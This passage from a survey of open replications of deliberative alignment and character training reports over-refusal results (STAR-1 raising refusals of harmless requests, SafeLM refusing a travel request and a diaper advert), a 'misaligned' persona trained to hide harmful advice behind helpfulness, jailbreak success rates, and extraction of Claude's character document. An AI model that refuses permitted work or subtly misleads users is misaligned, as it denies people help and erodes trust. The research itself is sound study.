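The rule-based training data for Llama was also scarce and unbalanced. GPT-4o kept only the examples with full marks for both reasoning and answer. For Llama, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model, 603 of 5,509 examples passed, or about one in ten. Of those, 353 were about privacy, and only one of the 135 examples about weapons of mass destruction passed. To get a balanced set of 500, the researchers took at most 50 per category and sampled from them with replacement. By their own counts, that leaves at most 257 different examples. Deepthought did better, with 1,489 of 3,509 passing. These pass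 rates show how much OpenAI's method depends on a model that can already apply rules correctly.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment). For each of 500 harmful requests, the model writes a trace and an answer. It gets a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its original behavior. Although every training request calls for a refusal, the models became slightly less likely to refuse harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama complied with 89.1 percent, up from 88.0, and Deepthought with 91.2 percent, up from 88.8. Scores on math and general knowledge barely changed.

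CADA did better than fine-tuning on the same kind of cases, which is good evidence that the reinforcement learning stage helps. But Jin and colleagues never ran reinforcement learning with the detailed rules, so the result doesn't show whether cases work better than rules in that stage. Deepthought also remained easy to jailbreak, and fine-tuning it on bare refusals protected it far better but made it less helpful. The project relied partly on a closed model, since GPT-4o sorted the requests for both methods and filtered the rule-based data.

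### Does a better teacher make a safer student?

A project that uses a separate teacher model has to choose one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, by Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and Furong Huang of the University of Maryland, tested seven open-weight reasoning models as teachers and six instruction-tuned models as students, in all 42 combinations. The teachers had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and the students 0.5 to 14 billion. The prompts came from STAR-1's full set of 41,000, and Llama Guard filtered the examples, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and judged the results.

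Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. The differences remained after reinforcement learning. Some teachers did poorly even with students built on the same base model. The clearer disadvantage of small teachers was that their students lost other skills. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 48 to 57 percent of its performance on math and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

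The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For a large share of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers often still came with reasoning in the teacher's style, so learning to deliberate didn't always lead a student to refuse.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with a copy of itself from before the training. At each token they measured how far the two models' probabilities differed, then averaged over the answer:

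D = (1/L) Σₜ KL(after ‖ before)

Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unsafe answers tended to have lower values of D, so the student had changed less on them. Comparing the two models' internal activations at the end of an answer separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly than D did. The researchers conclude that the unsafe behavior is left over from the original student.

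This seems plausible, but the measurement is a correlation. The training examples were all meant to be safe, so whatever caused the unsafe answers, the safe ones would look more like the training data and less like the original model. Swapping the original model while keeping the rest of the training fixed would test this more directly.

The measure is still useful for choosing among answers. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student generate eight answers and kept the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. Averaged over all combinations, this cut successful attacks by 28.2, 31.3 and 35.4 percent on three safety tests. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9, 35.3 and 48.0 percent. Using the method on ordinary questions lowered performance by 7.6 percent on grade-school math and 11.4 percent on general knowledge, and it requires generating eight times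 as much text. When a rebuild fails, the cause may be the starting checkpoint rather than anything OpenAI left out.

### Training a model on its own safe answers

If outside teachers have such unpredictable effects, a project might do better without one. *ThinkSafe*, by researchers at KAIST, the Korean company KRAFTON and UC Berkeley, has the student model write its own examples. For each harmful prompt, the pipeline adds an instruction to refuse it because it is harmful. The student answers harmless prompts normally. Llama Guard discards unsafe responses, the pipeline removes the added instructions, and the student trains on the remaining examples.

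This is the context distillation that OpenAI uses, with a short instruction in place of the rules. It rests on the idea that a model that complies with harmful requests may still be able to identify them as harmful.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for using the student's own answers. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y. A safety filter accepts some answers and rejects the rest. Let α be the probability that the filter accepts the original model's answer.

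Now sample from the original model and keep only what passes. The accepted answers keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities have to add up to one, so each is divided by α:

p⁺(y) = p(y)/α for accepted answers, and 0 for all others.

Let r be any other way of answering that uses only accepted answers, such as a teacher's filtered output. Its distance from the original model is

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y)/p(y)]

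where the sum covers the accepted answers. For those answers, p(y) = α p⁺(y). Substituting this into the formula and separating the logarithm gives

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ p⁺) − log α

The term −log α depends only on the original model and the filter, so it is the same for every r. The term KL(r ‖ p⁺) is never negative, and it is zero only if r and p⁺ are identical. The smallest possible distance is therefore −log α, which occurs only when r is p⁺, the distribution of the model's own filtered answers.

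Suppose the original model helps with a harmful request 50 percent of the time, refuses with an explanation 40 percent of the time and refuses curtly 10 percent of the time. Filtering out the harmful answers leaves 80 percent explanations and 20 percent curt refusals, at a distance of log 2, or 0.69, from the original model. An equally safe teacher might give 20 percent explanations and 80 percent curt refusals. Imitating that teacher means moving a distance of 1.52. The extra 0.83 changes how the student refuses but doesn't make it safer.

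The formula also helps reconcile this argument with Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that unsafe answers stay close to the original model. If the original model almost never refuses, α is tiny and −log α is large, so any safe version of the model has to be far from the original. Filtering the model's own answers avoids only the change that safety doesn't require.

A small α also means that few answers survive the filter, so *ThinkSafe* adds the instruction to refuse. But the instruction can change the mix of accepted answers so that they no longer follow p⁺ exactly. If it made the model in the example choose the two kinds of refusal equally often, the extra distance would be 0.22, still well below the teacher's 0.83. *ThinkSafe* proves an upper limit on this extra distance, which depends on how unevenly the instruction boosts different safe answers. The method's answers are closer to the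 original model than a teacher's whenever the instruction adds less distance on harmful prompts than the teacher adds in total, with each kind of prompt weighted by its share of the data. This isn't guaranteed for every teacher.

Staying close to the original model also doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its skills, so the researchers tested those separately. Each safety figure below is the average of four rates (harmful responses on three tests and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts), so lower is better. Average reasoning accuracy is in parentheses.

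| Student | Before training | SafeChain | *STAR-1* | *ThinkSafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 (45.0) | 45.3 (39.9) | 41.9 (41.7) | 29.7 (44.0) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 (64.9) | 37.6 (60.9) | 25.6 (65.0) | 17.4 (64.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 (74.5) | 31.6 (73.9) | 20.4 (74.6) | 5.1 (77.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 (76.1) | 29.4 (78.7) | 15.4 (78.6) | 4.5 (78.4) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 (53.8) | 45.8 (53.5) | 47.7 (52.2) | 42.2 (57.3) |
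| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 (69.2) | 38.0 (69.3) | 38.0 (68.2) | 29.5 (69.6) |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 (67.7) | 33.7 (64.1) | 13.6 (64.5) | 19.1 (67.6) |

Self-generated data gave the best safety average for six of the seven students. The exception was the Llama-based R1-Distill-8B, which became safer with *STAR-1* but lost about three points on reasoning.

The comparison somewhat favors *ThinkSafe*, because Llama Guard both filtered its training data and judged which test responses were harmful. The SafeChain column is informative because both methods used the same prompts. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote SafeChain's answers without the instruction to refuse, so the two sets of answers differ in more than which model wrote them.

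A smaller experiment removed that difference by also giving the instruction to outside teachers. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each generated safety data for the other. The R1 student's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But training on the other model's data lowered both students' reasoning scores, Qwen's by 22.6 points. So an outside teacher can improve a student's safety more than self-training does, and the stronger argument for self-training is that it protects the student's other abilities.

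The instruction to refuse was essential. When the researchers omitted it, sampled five answers per prompt, and kept only the prompts for which all five were safe, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3, slightly worse than before training. If each answer to a prompt is safe with probability α, the prompt passes this filter with probability α⁵, which is 77 percent when α is 95 percent but only 3 percent when α is 50 percent. The data therefore consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well.

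Removing the traces from the refusals made the two larger R1 students much less safe. Their safety averages, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5 to 44.4 and from 19.1 to 33.7. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer, with its average falling from 29.6 to 27.0, but its reasoning score dropped by two points. Together with the STAR-1 results, this suggests that traces help most, but not all, models that already reason.

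The researchers also compared their method with reinforcement learning on the smallest Qwen model. They used GRPO, a common method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another, and included Llama Guard in the reward. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes answers and learns from the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has the instruction to refuse.

| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
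|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkSafe* | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| *ThinkSafe* with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The KL term makes the student match the original model's full token probabilities on harmless prompts. With this term, self-training was safer than both alternatives, about as good at reasoning and far faster. The result comes from one student with 0.6 billion parameters. The GRPO run also started without any fine-tuning on safe traces, whereas OpenAI runs reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning, so the result isn't evidence against OpenAI's procedure.

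ThinkSafe also doesn't show that a model can become safe without earlier safety training. It notes that the student must already know what is harmful, and a base model may not. An instruction to refuse can bring out that knowledge, but it can't supply a policy for harder cases like the dead mother's phone.

### Which of OpenAI's claims have outside support

These projects support OpenAI's claim that its method needs no human-written traces or answers, since they all used model-written examples and most of their student models became safer. Fine-tuning on traces that cite written rules also works outside OpenAI, though nobody has shown that the rules themselves account for much of the benefit.

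Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim of "highly precise adherence" to its own policies while those policies remain private. They could check whether a student model remembers and correctly applies its substitute rules, but the tests in these projects mostly count refusals. The difference matters because OpenAI wants models to be "right for the right reasons", as it writes in its paper's introduction (reprinted in the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3*). In one example from Jin and colleagues' paper, a student trained on rule-based traces refuses a question about smuggling rifles into a war zone, but wrongly cites a ban on weapons of mass destruction, an error that a refusal score would count as a success.

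OpenAI also reports that o1 became harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Outside results on harmless requests are mostly worse. Two student models trained on *STAR-1* complied with only 68.9 percent of harmless XSTest requests. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the harmful prompts and DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Adding as many as 915 of these examples to the training data raised compliance to 78.1 percent, but safety fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

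Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in an independent test, reported in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Training Qwen3-4B on STAR-1 raised its average safety from 65.7 to 90.2 percent, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 6.0 to 22.0 percent, and on the hardest set of these from 19.8 to 63.3 percent. They argue that training on explicit rules teaches a model to associate recalling a rule with refusing.

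Their alternative leaves the rules in a separate document that the model can look up. After supervised fine-tuning, the same Qwen model was safe 96.0 percent of the time and refused 16.3 percent of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning with rewards for both safety and helpfulness then raised the safety rate to 98.9 percent and cut refusals of harmless requests to 6.0 percent. An open model can therefore improve on both measures at once, though this one did not memorize the rules, and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped clean its training data. The result suggests that STAR-1's over-refusal comes partly from stopping after supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests.

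None of these projects repeated OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage, which OpenAI calls "high-compute" and which uses a judge model that is given the rules. CADA rewards the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. Pathmanathan and Huang follow OpenAI's order of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, but their reward comes from Llama Guard, which has its own categories of harm. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning gives the model a good starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its safety reasoning. Outsiders have tested the claim about fine-tuning much more thoroughly than the one about reinforcement learning.

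The claim about jailbreaks is also limited because the attacks used on o1 were designed for models without this training, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He expects new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. PAIR comes closer to testing this because it adapts to the model it attacks. It succeeded against Deepthought 76 percent of the time even after CADA, but Deepthought is a small model trained with a different method, so o1 could be much more resistant.

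The outside projects also have not tested OpenAI's starting point, which was a strong reasoning model with no safety training. They used smaller models, most of which already refused some harmful requests. A closer rebuild would have an open reasoning model without safety training write its own traces under published rules, then use an open judge with the same rules for both filtering and reinforcement learning.

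## Rebuilding Claude's character training from a short public description

Anthropic and OpenAI published full papers on Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, respectively. For character training, the part of Claude's training that shapes its personality and values, Anthropic published only a blog post, *Claude's Character* (2024). The post discusses at length which traits Anthropic wanted and why, but describes the training procedure in about a paragraph. Anthropic treats character as a safety matter as well as a product feature, because a model's dispositions affect how it acts in situations its developers didn't foresee. The company suggests that good character could also make a model more discerning about whether and why to decline a harmful request.

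### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3, released in 2024. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then wrote messages that a person might send and that were relevant to one of the traits. A hypothetical message for the trait quoted here comes from a man who is sure his novel is ready for publishers and pastes in its dull first chapter.

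Next, Claude read its traits and wrote several answers to each message. It then ranked the answers by how well they fit the traits, so an answer that kindly pointed out the slow opening should have ranked above one that called the opening gripping. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits, presumably through reinforcement learning as in Constitutional AI.

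Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, gave a similar account in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). She described the method as a variant of Constitutional AI "without any human data", which refers to the training examples. People still wrote the traits and, according to the blog post, closely checked how each one changed the model's behavior.

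Askell also explained why a written principle can be a poor guide to what the lab wants. If earlier training left a model too dismissive of some religious view, the researchers might write that it should "never ever ever" prefer a criticism of that view, because a milder wording would move its behavior only half as far as they wanted. Because such wording corrects a bias in one particular model, even a complete list of Claude's traits might give a different character to a model with different biases.

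Anthropic didn't publish the complete list of traits, the prompts, the amount of data or the training settings. It also reported no measurements, only that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, which it thought might be partly due to character training. Outsiders who rebuild character training therefore can't compare their results with Anthropic's scores, as they can with the Constitutional AI paper.

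### The open version

The most complete attempt, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), came more than a year later. It trained three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on 11 personas. Most describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are more about values: "flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness.

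Each persona has a constitution of about ten handwritten first-person statements. One from the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers wrote several prompts for each statement and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate similar ones. They combined these with prompts from LIMA, a public instruction dataset.

The first training stage uses direct preference optimization. The preferred answers come from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It answers every prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, along with instructions to express the traits without mentioning them. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers are the rejected ones. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, explains that the team chose GLM because it was unusually good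 at playing the personas.

The loss in direct preference optimization depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one does so faster. Maiya and colleagues added a small term to the loss to keep the preferred answer likely.

In the second stage, the student trains on text about itself. The researchers gave it the constitution again and asked it to reflect on its character in ten ways, such as writing a letter to an older version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography, and sampled 1,000 responses to each request. The student also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then removed the constitution and fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 transcripts. This is again context distillation, as in OpenAI's method, but it teaches a personality instead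 of safety rules.

One example from the paper shows the effect of each stage on the nonchalant Llama. A user asks whether it's normal to call the police about a neighbor's barking dog. The original model's reply lists six numbered considerations. After the first stage, the student's reply is conversational and sympathetic but still covers noise ordinances and animal control. After the second, the reply suggests that the dog may be bored and adds, "Or maybe just enjoy the free alarm system?"

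### Measuring a personality

Models describe their own personalities unreliably, so Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. They gave a model two traits drawn at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the model had picked. The team converted 25,000 of these judgments into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

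If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that the model picks A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A trait rated 200 points higher should win about 76 percent of the time. After each comparison, the winning trait gains points in proportion to how surprising the win was, and the other trait loses the same number.

The researchers then checked whether different models ranked the traits in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

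ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of traits and d is the difference between a trait's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Before training, the average correlation between the three models was 0.44. Qwen leaned toward methodical and formal traits, while Gemma favored excitable ones. After training on the loving constitution, the average rose to 0.87.

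So the training largely overrode the differences between three companies' models, but it is less clear what they converged on. All three students had imitated the same teacher, GLM, so some of the agreement could reflect GLM's habits rather than the constitution. A control group trained on GLM's answers without any constitution would have separated these two influences, but the paper doesn't include one. GLM was also the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular, and they recommend checking it with human raters.

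They also found that training suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones, even though the constitutions describe only desired behavior. They take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Some traits' scores had to fall, because Elo points gained by one trait are lost by others. But the scores that fell were those of opposite traits, such as arrogance in the loving persona, which supports their interpretation, though the rejected answers in the first stage may have taught some of this directly.

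### Does the character hold up?

A model that is only playing a role should drop it when asked. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the 11 personas from a model's answers, then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts. Models that had the constitution only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering, which adds a persona's direction to the model's internal activations, preserved the personas better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models stayed in character most reliably on average.

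A second test started each conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model, in the standard assistant's style. The trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines what share of a persona's examples it finds with how often its labels are right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
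| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helps, but the paper doesn't show why. That stage adds about 8 million tokens of training in the persona's voice to the 6 million in the first stage, and any extra data in that voice might have had a similar effect.

The researchers also tested the three value-related personas on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The averages of the five scores are as follows.

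| Student | Before training | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 56.0% | 56.6% | 51.5% |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses, possibly because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. This is true of the average scores but not of every test. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 percent to 47.9 percent with the flourishing persona and 47.4 percent with the loving one. Gains of more than 10 points on another benchmark offset these drops in Qwen's average.

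None of these tests measures whether the models refuse harmful requests. The paper does show Llama's answers to someone who wants to buy steroids. The original model declines in one sentence, and five personas also decline, each in its own style. The sarcastic one accuses the user of trying to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. A single prompt isn't enough to show that refusals generally survive the training.

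### How closely it follows Anthropic's description

Lambert calls the project "the first open replication of the frontier recipe" in a lecture for the RLHF Book's companion course, but a step-by-step comparison supports a weaker description.

| Step | Anthropic's description | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | First-person statements by researchers | First-person statements by researchers |
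| Prompts | Claude writes them for each trait | Researchers and Llama 3.3 70B write them; LIMA supplies others |
| Answers | Claude writes several with the traits in view | GLM writes one with the traits in view; the student writes one without them |
| Choice of the better answer | Claude ranks its own answers | Always GLM's answer |
| Use of the preferences | Preference model | Direct preference optimization |
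| Training on self-descriptions | Not mentioned | 12,000 transcripts |
| Human checking | Researchers examine the effect of each trait | Researchers revise constitutions after testing early models |

The traits are the part of the project that best matches Anthropic's description. Like the sample traits in Anthropic's 2024 post, they are first-person statements. Lambert contrasts the project's "I am" statements with Anthropic's constitutions, which ask a judge to choose the better response, but that contrast applies to the earlier constitutions and not to the 2024 sample traits.

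The largest difference from Anthropic's method is that the open version has no self-ranking. In Anthropic's version, the same model writes all the answers with the same traits in view, so the ranking reflects how well each answer expresses those traits. In the open version, the two answers come from different models, so the student can learn to prefer GLM's phrasing, length and formatting along with the character. The open version's first stage is distillation from an outside teacher, which Anthropic's description doesn't include.

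The project is a loose rebuild of Claude's character training. No closed model wrote the training answers, so it didn't distill Claude. The project shows that a short list of first-person traits can give an open model a lasting personality, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn a character by ranking its own answers.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how closely the two procedures match in scale, settings or results. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a research post that applied the open version's first stage to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, notes that outsiders don't know the exact details of Anthropic's method "then or now". Anthropic's method has also changed. In late 2025, the company confirmed that it had used supervised training on a long document about Claude's character, after a researcher extracted passages of it from the model. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell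 (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the document's successor, a 20,000-word constitution that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The open version's second stage also trains a model on text about itself, but this similarity to Anthropic's later practice doesn't show that Claude 3's training included such a stage.

### An author from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, the paper's last author, works at Anthropic. The other three were at the University of Cambridge, the research fellowship program MATS and Ai2. Lambert, the Ai2 author, writes that he advised Maiya on the project.

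Hubinger's involvement doesn't make the open version Anthropic's method. The paper cites the company's public posts and states that the full details have not been disclosed. It credits published research on how models pick up traits and beliefs from synthetic text for the idea behind the second stage. Hubinger's working at Anthropic is also little reason to doubt the measurements, because the code and training data are public and anyone can rerun the tests on most of the trained models, though the team restricts access to the riskier ones.

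But his involvement weakens the project as evidence that Anthropic's post gave outsiders enough to work from. Someone who knows what worked inside the company can steer colleagues away from dead ends without revealing anything confidential, perhaps without noticing. Readers can't tell whether this happened. Later replications by outsiders don't settle this, because they start from the method in the open version's paper rather than from the post. The cleanest test would be for a team with no ties to Anthropic to work from the 2024 post alone.

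This weakness matters little in practice, because much of what the project did isn't in the description. It would matter more if the rebuild had followed Anthropic's steps closely and the question were whether researchers could guess the missing settings.

### What others changed

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* is the follow-up closest to an independent check, but it didn't train anything. It ran the same classifier on new answers from the released models for ten of the personas. In chat, the F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The follow-up presents this as a reproduction of the original paper's 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, though those figures come from the harder "Tell me more" test.

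They then had the models use software tools to do office tasks that ended with an email. The scores on the text of the emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character remained. This suggests that a character learned in chat may not fully carry over to other work, but the classifier had learned the personas from chat answers and may be worse at recognizing them in emails. A commenter on the post also suggested that the models might tone down their personality in any email, whether or not they were working as agents, which would be sensible for a sarcastic assistant writing to a client.

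In *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, the developer bledden, who also tried Constitutional AI on a base model, rearranged the procedure so that the model trains first on self-reflection, then on dialogues with and without a system prompt, and finally on preferences. bledden wrote five new personas, including a curious astrophysicist and a warm storyteller, and completed 47 of 440 planned training runs on Llama 3.1 8B before running out of money. The average score for matching the character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of hostile prompts that made the model break character fell from 65 to 35 percent.

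bledden lists the paper's main claims as confirmed, which goes too far. The gain credited to preference training, 0.22, is the gain from all three stages together. The scoring also seems lenient. Without a system prompt, the trained model stayed in character 84 percent of the time, but the untrained model scored 64 percent on the same measure. bledden ran no standard capability benchmarks.

In a blog post named after the paper, *Open Character Training*, mo tests whether larger models take on a character as easily as smaller ones. mo trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to be sycophantic. The smaller model went along with a user who believed the Earth is flat, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but maintained that the Earth is round. Training also changed the smaller model's trait ranking more on a reduced version of the revealed-preference test, where the correlation between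 rankings before and after training was 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the larger model. This is only a hint that size matters, because mo tested one persona and the two models come from different releases.

mo also tried something nearer to Anthropic's description: training a preference model, then using reinforcement learning to raise the student's score. It went badly. The 8-billion-parameter student settled into short answers with repetitive openings, and the variety of its word choices, measured as entropy, fell by 43 percent. Holding the student closer to its original behavior and skipping the initial fine-tuning removed these habits, but then it didn't become sycophantic at all.

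mo blames the preference model, which had learned from pairs in which GLM wrote every preferred answer and Llama every rejected one. It could score well by recognizing GLM's style, without learning anything about sycophancy. If that diagnosis is right, Anthropic's self-ranking is more than a way to save on human labels. When one model writes all the answers, a preference model can't use authorship as a shortcut. mo proposed using a judge with the constitution in its prompt, but didn't run that experiment. An anonymous project wiki, *Building the zoo*, reports a related failure. In small trial runs before a rerun on 134 traits, plain direct preference optimization collapsed until the team added the paper's extra loss term.

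In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced the outside teacher with on-policy self-distillation, putting the constitution in the system prompt of a frozen copy of the model. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

The researchers' constitution describes a specific degree of caution about money and other resources, so the model's choices can be right or wrong. A gain of x dollars has utility u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), which makes a coin flip for $100 worth about $38. A model with this trait should take a sure $40 over the coin flip, but also prefer a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. They could therefore score its choices without asking a judge model whether the choices seemed in character.

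The students' training data consisted of open-ended situations and never included the benchmark's format. On the benchmark, both Gemma students came close to the performance of a model that had the constitution in its prompt, while the Qwen students improved much less. The order changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best student from each Qwen model then averaged 90 and 95 percent, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the benchmark's format. On Gemma, the directly trained models matched or beat the character-trained students.

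This is better evidence than the persona tests that a written character can guide decisions as well as tone. It also supports Anthropic's choice to write most of the sample traits in its post as statements of identity. On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than statements of procedure beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control".

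The largest Gemma student, however, turned down favorable gambles on every question that tested its degree of caution, so it had learned to be cautious without learning how cautious to be. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the constitution didn't ask for. *Side Effects of Character Training*, which tested character-trained models against one another's constitutions, likewise found that most adopted the intended values but also changed in other ways. Anthropic's researchers catch such problems by checking each trait's effect by hand, but the company has published almost nothing about how.

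## How closed-model behavior enters projects meant to be independent

Maiya and colleagues trained their character models on answers from GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, so no closed model wrote the training data. But US agencies later accused GLM's developer, Z.ai, and five other Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If GLM was trained on Claude's outputs, the character models could have picked up some of Claude's character through GLM, even without Anthropic's description of the method.

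Contamination is closed-model behavior that reaches a student model by a route the project didn't intend or report. Possible routes include open-weight teachers, pre-training data, starting checkpoints and judges.

### Chatbot text in pre-training data

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have posted its answers online ever since. If a base model is trained on recent web text, its training data probably includes many of ChatGPT's refusals.

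In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models refuse harmful requests before any chat training. They gave 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to three base models and to a chat model built on each. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

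Two of the base models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. They also seem to refuse by the same internal mechanism as chat models. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction from a base model's activations, it almost stopped refusing. When they added the direction, the model refused most harmful requests, even if the direction came from the chat version. Chat training had apparently strengthened a tendency to refuse that was already present in these base models.

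Meta's LLaMA 1 7B is a useful control because its web data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's answers. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations, presumably because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Subtracting the refusal direction also didn't stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. ChatGPT's text may therefore have influenced how newer base models refuse more than whether they refuse. Kissane and colleagues caution that the differences could be due to LLaMA 1 being a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the request.

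Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A comment on the post describes a test of Pythia 12B, an open model whose training data also predate ChatGPT. The model refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. With a system prompt describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it couldn't do the task.

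Developers can also deliberately shape the pre-training data of a model they call "base". Another commenter pointed out that Alibaba's pre-training data for Qwen2 included text from earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Either choice could increase refusals even if the data contained no stray ChatGPT text.

More recent base models refuse too, as bledden found when Llama-3.2-3B refused the first, blunt set of test prompts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence, because its researchers pre-trained the base models themselves. Attacks succeeded 9.89 percent of the time against the baseline model, compared with 2.92 and 1.01 percent against two versions with safety reflections in their pre-training data. None of the three had been fine-tuned. Pre-training text can thus make a base model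 considerably safer, although stray refusals from the web are probably much sparser than text added on purpose.

A closed model can also influence pre-training by helping to choose the text. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labeled, then used it to filter 600 billion tokens. The filtering, together with other measures such as adding refusal dialogues, cut the attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent.

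The SafeLM model was the open teacher in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, so that project's student was trained indirectly on GPT-4's judgments. SafeLM also has odd habits that a student might copy. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM refused a request about a trip to Japan because a Shakespearean style was "not appropriate", and refused to design a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with children's products.

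### Instruction-tuned checkpoints

An instruction-tuned checkpoint reflects both its developer's safety training and any closed-model answers the developer used. A team that fine-tuned Tülu 3 on only human-written data would still start with refusals learned from OpenAI's models. Ai2 documents this, but many developers of open-weight models disclose much less about their fine-tuning data.

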